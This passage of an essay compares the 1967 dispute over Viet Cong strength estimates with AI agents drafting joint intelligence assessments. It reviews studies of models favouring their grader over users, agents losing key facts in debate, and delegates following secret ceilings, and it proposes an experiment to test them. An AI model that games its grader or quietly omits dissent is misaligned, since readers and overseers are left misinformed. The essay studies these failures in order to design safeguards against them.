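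These two possibilities are difficult to tell apart from outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, gives a programming example. If a model comes to believe that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop and starts writing loops that way, it may be trying to get a higher score, or it may have guessed that the user has the same preference and be trying to help.

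They avoided this problem by training the model further on invented documents, written to make it believe that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. When those wishes conflict in a task, the model's choice shows which it gives more weight. Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader's wishes more than the earlier ones did.

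Hawkins faced a conflict of this kind in 1967. His readers wanted to know how large the enemy was, but the superiors who judged his work wanted a total under 300,000. He knew about the conflict, and it evidently troubled him, since he told Allen about it at the time. A model that has learned to favor what its grader wants might give the convenient figure without being told to, leaving nothing in its messages that looks like an order.

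How far this applies to a drafting system depends on what its grader rewards. The agencies already evaluate finished assessments against ODNI's analytic standards, and the CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with such standards. One standard requires a clear main message up front. The requirement to report differences between agencies is a single sentence at the end of the standard on changes in judgement. If someone trained a drafting model on scores that gave full marks for a clear message and few for recording a disagreement, the model would learn to leave disagreements out, though ODNI intends the opposite.

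The result is limited evidence about AI drafters. It came from unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, and safety training might weaken the effect or only make it less visible. Choosing between a grader and a user also differs from negotiating. The experiment had no second agent with opposing instructions and no joint text, and neither did Ni and Zou's test, in which agents told what to report complied almost every time. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that an AI drafter would defend a figure because its principal wanted it. That two such drafters would then drop the figure they could not agree on is an inference that neither experiment tested.

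An experiment could test that. In every run, two agents would receive the same evidence from August 1967 and have to agree on a table of enemy strength. In half of the runs, one agent would also have secret instructions to keep the total from exceeding 300,000. If the irregulars disappeared from the table much more often in those runs, the ceiling would be the cause.

### Careers, logs and copies

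An AI negotiator would be safer than Carver in some respects. Unlike Helms, it has no seat at the President's lunches to lose, and it has no old friend on the other side of the negotiation. According to Reuters' sources, some analysts now avoid unwelcome findings for fear of political retaliation, and a model has no career to damage. But the official who writes its instructions does. If he is afraid, he can make the model just as cautious with a one-sentence instruction that leaves out his reason. Training can also create some of the same pressure as a career, by rewarding whatever pleases the reviewer.

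A more solid advantage is that AI agents' negotiations can be run again. Nobody could rerun the Saigon talks without MACV's ceiling to see what Carver would have signed. An inspector could remove an instruction from an AI agent, repeat the session and compare the texts. The inspector would have to know which instruction to remove, and would need many runs because models also change their answers without any outside cause, as Hao and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

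AI drafters should also leave better records. Historians waited decades for the cables of September 1967 and still cannot be sure they have them all. Software can routinely save every message between two agents. ODNI's directive requires agencies to make their AI auditable, and to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. But an agency could dispute whether its negotiating instructions count as data in that sense. The agency would also conduct the audits itself, with results that intelligence personnel can review. The CIA similarly investigated its own conduct in 1968, found no fault, and kept the report secret.

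A log is useful only if someone has a reason to open it, and in 1967 that reason came from people who told others what was happening. Hawkins told Allen about the ceiling. Meacham complained in letters to his wife, who kept them. Adams protested for years and buried documents in the woods. An order to falsify a count had to pass through officers who could resent it, remember it and eventually testify. A line in an AI agent's prompt might pass through only two or three people, and the agent would not complain about it privately, as Meacham did. In 2025, Gabbard's chief of staff had to ask a human chairman for a rewrite, which gave the chairman a chance to object. An AI drafter could have produced the new version within a minute.

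Under ODNI's labelling rule, a watermark shows readers that AI helped write a passage, but not what the AI's principal told it to avoid.

AI drafters could also come to treat agreement as a goal in itself. Helms told Kent to make every effort to avoid dissent because an open split would have embarrassed him, and everyone involved understood this as a preference about presentation. A system that managers judge by how quickly its drafts clear coordination would have the same preference built in, because every dissenting footnote would count against it as a delay, including the ones readers most needed.

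The danger with the least precedent in 1967 is that several agencies might draft with copies of the same model. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and MACV had separate staffs who read captured documents, and when several of them independently concluded that the enemy was much larger, their agreement was real evidence. Agencies that used the same model might agree because it had misread a document in the same way each time. ODNI wants agencies to share AI systems and make them work together, which saves money but makes such shared errors more likely. The CIA wants to buy from several vendors so that no single company can restrict its work. That would also give some protection against shared errors, as long as the other agencies did not all choose the same vendor and the vendors' models did not make the same mistakes.

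## Drafting rules that could keep disagreement in the text

An agency can keep its negotiator's instructions secret, whether the negotiator is a person or an AI agent. The other agencies have more control over the drafting procedure. Four rules would limit what negotiators can do to a joint text:

1. Each party records its estimate before the discussion, and the text gives the spread.
2. Anyone who changes a figure states a reason and ties it to evidence.
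3. Nobody drops a category without printing its last estimate and saying who objected to it.
4. The drafters combine independent answers by vote or average, instead of seeking a figure that everyone will sign.

The 1967 estimate would have failed all four.

### What American rules already require

Some of this is already law. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 ended the CIA Director's control of national estimates and made ODNI responsible for the quality of analysis. According to its *IC Analytic Standards*, ODNI must assign a person or office to ensure that finished intelligence is timely, objective, "independent of political considerations" and based on all available sources. The National Intelligence University says that Congress acted partly because the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons stated confidence without explaining it. Under the Act, reviewers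 must check whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (ICD 203) sets out the detailed duties. Its first version dates from 21 June 2007 and the current one from 2 January 2015. The Director approved the standards again in June 2023. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their major judgements, and separate evidence from assumptions. According to ODNI's summary, they must also explain whether a judgement has changed and bring significant analytic differences to readers' attention.

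These duties would have helped in 1967 by requiring the estimators to explain why their printed total was lower than in July 1966. But an agency could read the duty to explain changes as covering only published judgements, and the figure of 120,000 irregulars had appeared only in a draft. Once all the agencies had accepted the Saigon terms, none formally disagreed, so the drafters could also have claimed there was no difference to report. The four rules go further because they apply while the parties are still bargaining.

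### Putting first estimates on record

MACV came to Saigon with a total of 298,000, and the Washington draft had 431,000 to 491,000. Printing both would have shown readers that the agencies disagreed by at least 133,000, without anyone having to change his mind.

The record would have been even more useful if someone had made it earlier and asked individuals for their views. By September, MACV's figure was a command position, so a rule that collected one figure from each agency would have missed the doubts of officers such as Hawkins.

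Experiments with AI agents support having everyone record an answer before seeing the others'. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out which part of their own system had caused a failure. The researchers tested three models on three sets of cases, one of them from a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. When each agent wrote its own assessment and then voted privately, the group beat a single AI evaluator in all nine combinations of model and case set.

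In another version, the agents read one another's assessments before voting. In the trading firm, this cut accuracy by 49 percentage points for two models and by about 13 for the third. The cases contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from the future, and most of the assessments mentioned it. Agents that had identified the real culprit on their own also accused the analyst who used the feed, so the group often blamed the wrong one. Letting the agents question one another afterwards recovered part of the loss for two of the models and none for the third.

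Sharing made little difference to accuracy in the other two sets of cases, which had no such distraction, and finding a fault is a different task from estimating a quantity. Still, the result is a good reason to collect the agents' first answers separately, because once they have read one another's views, nobody can recover what each would have said alone.

### A reason for every changed figure

The second rule would have caused the most trouble over the administrative services, where neither side had persuaded the other. To explain the CIA's last cut to its range honestly, the delegates would have had to say that they had compromised between the two sides' figures. They would also have had to explain why they lowered a range for guerrillas that both sides had already accepted.

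The rule would have been less effective in the dispute over the irregulars, because the evidence was so uncertain that a competent negotiator could have found a respectable reason for almost any figure. Carver's explanation to Bunker, that people might misuse a number, would not have counted as evidence about the Viet Cong. But MACV could have replied that many of the irregulars were unarmed, that they had suffered losses, and that the documents were unreliable.

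An AI negotiator could come up with reasons for dropping a dissent faster than a human analyst could, so a rule that only requires reasons might produce more convincing excuses. Someone has to check the reasons against the evidence.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a record of reasons can help such a checker. In the study, three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and stated in each round whether they had changed their answer and why. Their final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these, about a quarter.

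He and colleagues then trained a small statistical program on the debate records to decide when to overrule the majority. It considered signs such as whether the dissenter had held its position, which agents had introduced new arguments, and whether any agent had switched without a substantive reason. When the program overruled the majority, it was right 81.2 percent of the time. A language model that judged the same records did more harm than good, probably because it shared the debaters' blind spots. *Minority Sentinel* did not include a comparison group of agents that gave no reasons, so it does not test the rule itself.

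Another approach is to examine only the points where the agents' arguments diverge. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that first merges duplicate arguments, so that five agents repeating one mistake do not count as five pieces of evidence. In the dispute over service troops, an auditor would have gone straight to the one document MACV's analysts relied on and the paragraph in it that supported Adams.

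Agents may also respond to who gave an answer rather than to its content. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this by removing the labels that told an agent which earlier answer was its own and which was a peer's. On medical questions, this reduced the share of disagreements in which Qwen-32B adopted the peer's answer from 80 to 51 percent, and raised the share in which it kept its own from 19 to 49 percent. Removing the labels also cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers for wrong ones by 64.3 percent, but cut the rate at which it corrected wrong answers by only 14.9 percent.

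The labels shifted preference toward the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. Batra and colleagues found the opposite in the three models they tested, which gave a text more weight when it appeared to be their own. Removing the labels guards against both tendencies.

Anonymity would have done little in Saigon, where everyone knew who wanted the 298,000 estimate. Choi and colleagues hid only whether a response was an agent's own or a peer's, not rank or institution, and an agent with a secret ceiling on the estimate would argue for it no matter who was speaking. Anonymity might help AI drafters while they weigh the evidence, but the published text should restore the names.

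### No silent omissions

Under the third rule, the 1967 table would have had a line such as "Irregulars: 120,000 in the August draft; omitted at MACV's request". A reader who added that number to the other categories would have got more than 400,000, the kind of total that Komer had called politically unacceptable. MACV would have gained nothing by having the number left out, because the line recording the omission would have disclosed it.

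Of the four rules, this one would have changed the estimate most directly, since the missing line accounted for at least three-quarters of the drop from the August draft. It might also have prevented an agreement, because MACV could have refused to go on. Helms would then have had to issue two totals or let the Defense Intelligence Agency dissent. Either would have shown what the agencies believed more accurately than the text he issued.

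Negotiators would look for ways around the rule. They could cut a figure to 20,000 in one draft and drop it in the next, so the text should include the first estimate as well as the last. They could also merge two categories, or leave an awkward category out of the first draft. The rule would not have applied to MACV's press briefings, so the public would still have heard 242,000.

AI agents lose inconvenient details even when nobody wants them to. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 1,754 ethical dilemmas and news stories into short factual statements and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. They then gave each agent some of these statements and a starting position, and let the agents discuss the issue for three rounds.

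By the end, between 21.7 and 72.4 percent of the important facts had disappeared from every agent's answer, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could communicate. GPT-4.1 agents working on news stories lost 67.8 percent, compared with 19.2 percent when they went through three rounds without communicating. The facts that remained tended to be the more general ones. Another model rated the remaining facts as misleading when taken together in 58.4 percent of the news cases, although each fact was true.

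Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely helped them keep the important facts. Protecting dissent is therefore not enough, because two agencies can keep disagreeing after both have stopped mentioning the evidence that would settle the dispute. Mixing models from three companies helped more, preserving 59.8 percent of the important facts, compared with 35.7 percent for a mix of three GPT versions.

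Wan and colleagues suggested shared lists of evidence and explicit tracking of caveats, but did not test them. Tables of figures are simple to check. A program can compare each draft with the one before and reject any version that drops a line without a note. This doesn't require judging how strong the Viet Cong were. Checking whether a rewritten paragraph still contains its warning is much harder.

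### Votes, averages and consensus

Averaging MACV's 298,000 with 461,000, the middle of the August range, gives 379,500. That is 63,000 above the middle of the range agreed in Saigon.

A median would have protected the result better against one party's extreme figure, but only if the other figures were independent. Suppose the Defense Intelligence Agency had reported 450,000, the low end of the range that one of its analysts said the agency's own work supported. The median of 298,000, 450,000 and 461,000 is 450,000, and MACV could not have lowered it by reporting 200,000 instead of 298,000. But the agency was defending MACV's position, so two of the three figures would have been 298,000, and so would the median.

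Experiments with AI agents do not settle whether voting is better than consensus. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared four kinds of vote and three levels of consensus, using three agents that ran on the same model and played different experts. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on average in three reasoning tests, and consensus 2.8 points higher in three tests of knowledge. The average for reasoning conceals a wide range:

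| Test | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |

Consensus did better on the reading questions that the given text could not answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), which seems to report the same experiments, suggests that an agent mistakenly accepts a plausible answer and proposes it, and the others then vote for it. This result favours consensus when the right response may be that nobody knows. However, the agents voted only after three rounds of discussion, so their votes were not independent.

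Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who also studied labels, made the cleaner comparison in *Debate or Vote*. They compared a majority vote among five copies of a model, taken before any discussion, with several forms of debate. Across seven tests, the vote was right 76.9 percent of the time for a Qwen model and the best form of debate 73.8 percent. For a Llama model, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent. The vote's whole advantage with Qwen came from the simple arithmetic test. Without that test, the Qwen vote scores 73.2 percent and the same form of debate 73.4 percent, while the Llama vote stays about two points ahead.

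They also give a mathematical reason why debate might add nothing. Suppose an agent's belief consists of three units for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It adds one unit for whatever answer a similar peer gives. Its expected belief in the right answer is then

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before. A majority vote among five such agents, answering independently, is right about 68 percent of the time. But the model counts peers' answers and ignores their arguments, so it leaves out the main way in which a discussion could help.

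In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that discussion did help with a task closer to estimating the size of an army. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google looked at photographs of a jar and estimated how many discs it held, which ranged from 38 to 589. They then exchanged very short messages until they agreed on a number. The agreed numbers were typically off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the average of the models' first estimates. The groups also did better than averaging at forecasting matches at the 2026 World Cup.

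Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking. This may explain part of the conflict with *Debate or Vote*, whose main tests used copies. It also adds to the case against letting every agency draft with the same system. However, Google's model alone beat the mixed groups on both the jars and the football. It was also the weakest of the three at judging scientific papers and spotting sabotage, so nobody could have safely chosen it in advance.

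On this evidence, a strict ban on seeking consensus would go too far. Any of the agents that counted discs could have held out against a consensus, but unlike MACV's delegates, none had a reason to want a low number. A better rule would let the parties talk, then ask each for a private figure again. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did this with the jars, and the private estimates after the discussion were at least as accurate as the consensus. An estimate could include the averages from before and after the talks, so that readers could see how much the discussion had changed the figure.

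### What the rules would cost

A President deciding whether to send more troops may reasonably want one figure, since a range of 298,000 to 491,000 is of little help. An estimate could give a best figure first, but the range would have to appear beside it in the conclusions, or readers could miss it as easily as the 1967 warning.

Publication also gives each party a reason to adjust its first estimate. Knowing that its opening figure might reach the newspapers, MACV would probably have imposed the ceiling sooner. Voting has a similar weakness. Kaesberg and colleagues note that a voter may support an option he likes less to block one he likes even less. Sealing the first estimates until the text is final would make it harder for each side to respond to the other's figure, but it would not stop a commander from telling his staff what to write.

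An inspector could give an AI drafter the evidence and record its estimate before the agency tells it whom it represents, so that any later change would be visible. Nobody could have done this with Hawkins. The remedy is only partial, because it would fail if the agency had already trained the model to prefer certain answers or had chosen evidence to suit them.

### An experiment with the 1967 evidence

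Researchers could extend the proposed test of a secret ceiling to cover the four rules. One AI delegate would represent the CIA and another would represent MACV. Both would receive the same declassified evidence from before the Saigon conference, including the captured reports from Binh Dinh and Phu Yen, MACV's returns from the provinces, and the population figures. Neither delegate would see either side's totals.

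Current models have probably read about the dispute and the trial, so the researchers should rename the places and organisations and multiply every number by the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, for example, a ceiling of 300,000 becomes 210,000. They should also ask each model whether it recognises the case, and exclude the runs in which it does.

The MACV delegate would have one of three sets of instructions:

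- represent the command, with no preferred result;
- argue that part-time militia are not a military threat, with no limit on the total;
- keep the total under the ceiling, and keep this instruction secret.

The second version is meant to separate the effects of an honest dispute over definitions, which is how Wirtz explains the quarrel, from those of a fixed total. The researchers would run each of the three versions without a drafting rule and then with each of the four rules, for 15 combinations. At 100 negotiations per combination, they would run 1,500 in total.

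The researchers would collect each delegate's private estimate for every category before telling it whom it represented, after giving it its instructions, and after it signed. In every round of the talks, they could also ask each delegate for a public and a private answer, as Mansuri and colleagues did. With six rounds, each negotiation would take about 30 model calls and the whole experiment about 45,000, which a university laboratory could manage.

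All the delegates should receive the same neutrally worded request for a joint text, because Mansuri and colleagues found that agents hid their disagreement more often when told to value cohesion than when told to answer honestly.

The main result would be the share of the private disagreement that survives in the text, measured as the width of the published range divided by the width of the private one. In 1967 the opening positions ran from 298,000 to 491,000, a width of 193,000, and the printed categories added up to a range 35,000 wide. That makes the share about 18 percent, though this uses official positions because nobody recorded private ones. The researchers would also count how often the militia line disappeared, and ask people who had read only the conclusions how large the enemy was and whether the agencies disagreed.

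If the line disappeared as often without a ceiling as with one, asking for a joint text might be enough to hide a disagreement. The MACV delegate's private estimate might also drop as soon as it read its instructions. In that case, recording estimates afterward would be useless, and an inspector would have to get the model's estimate before it saw the instructions.

Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that an agent's private answer is what it believes, and the same caution would apply here. The delegates also couldn't be scored for accuracy, since the true number of irregulars is still unknown. Some delegates might refuse the secret instruction or reveal it to the other side. The researchers should report those runs separately, because Hawkins also told Allen about his ceiling.
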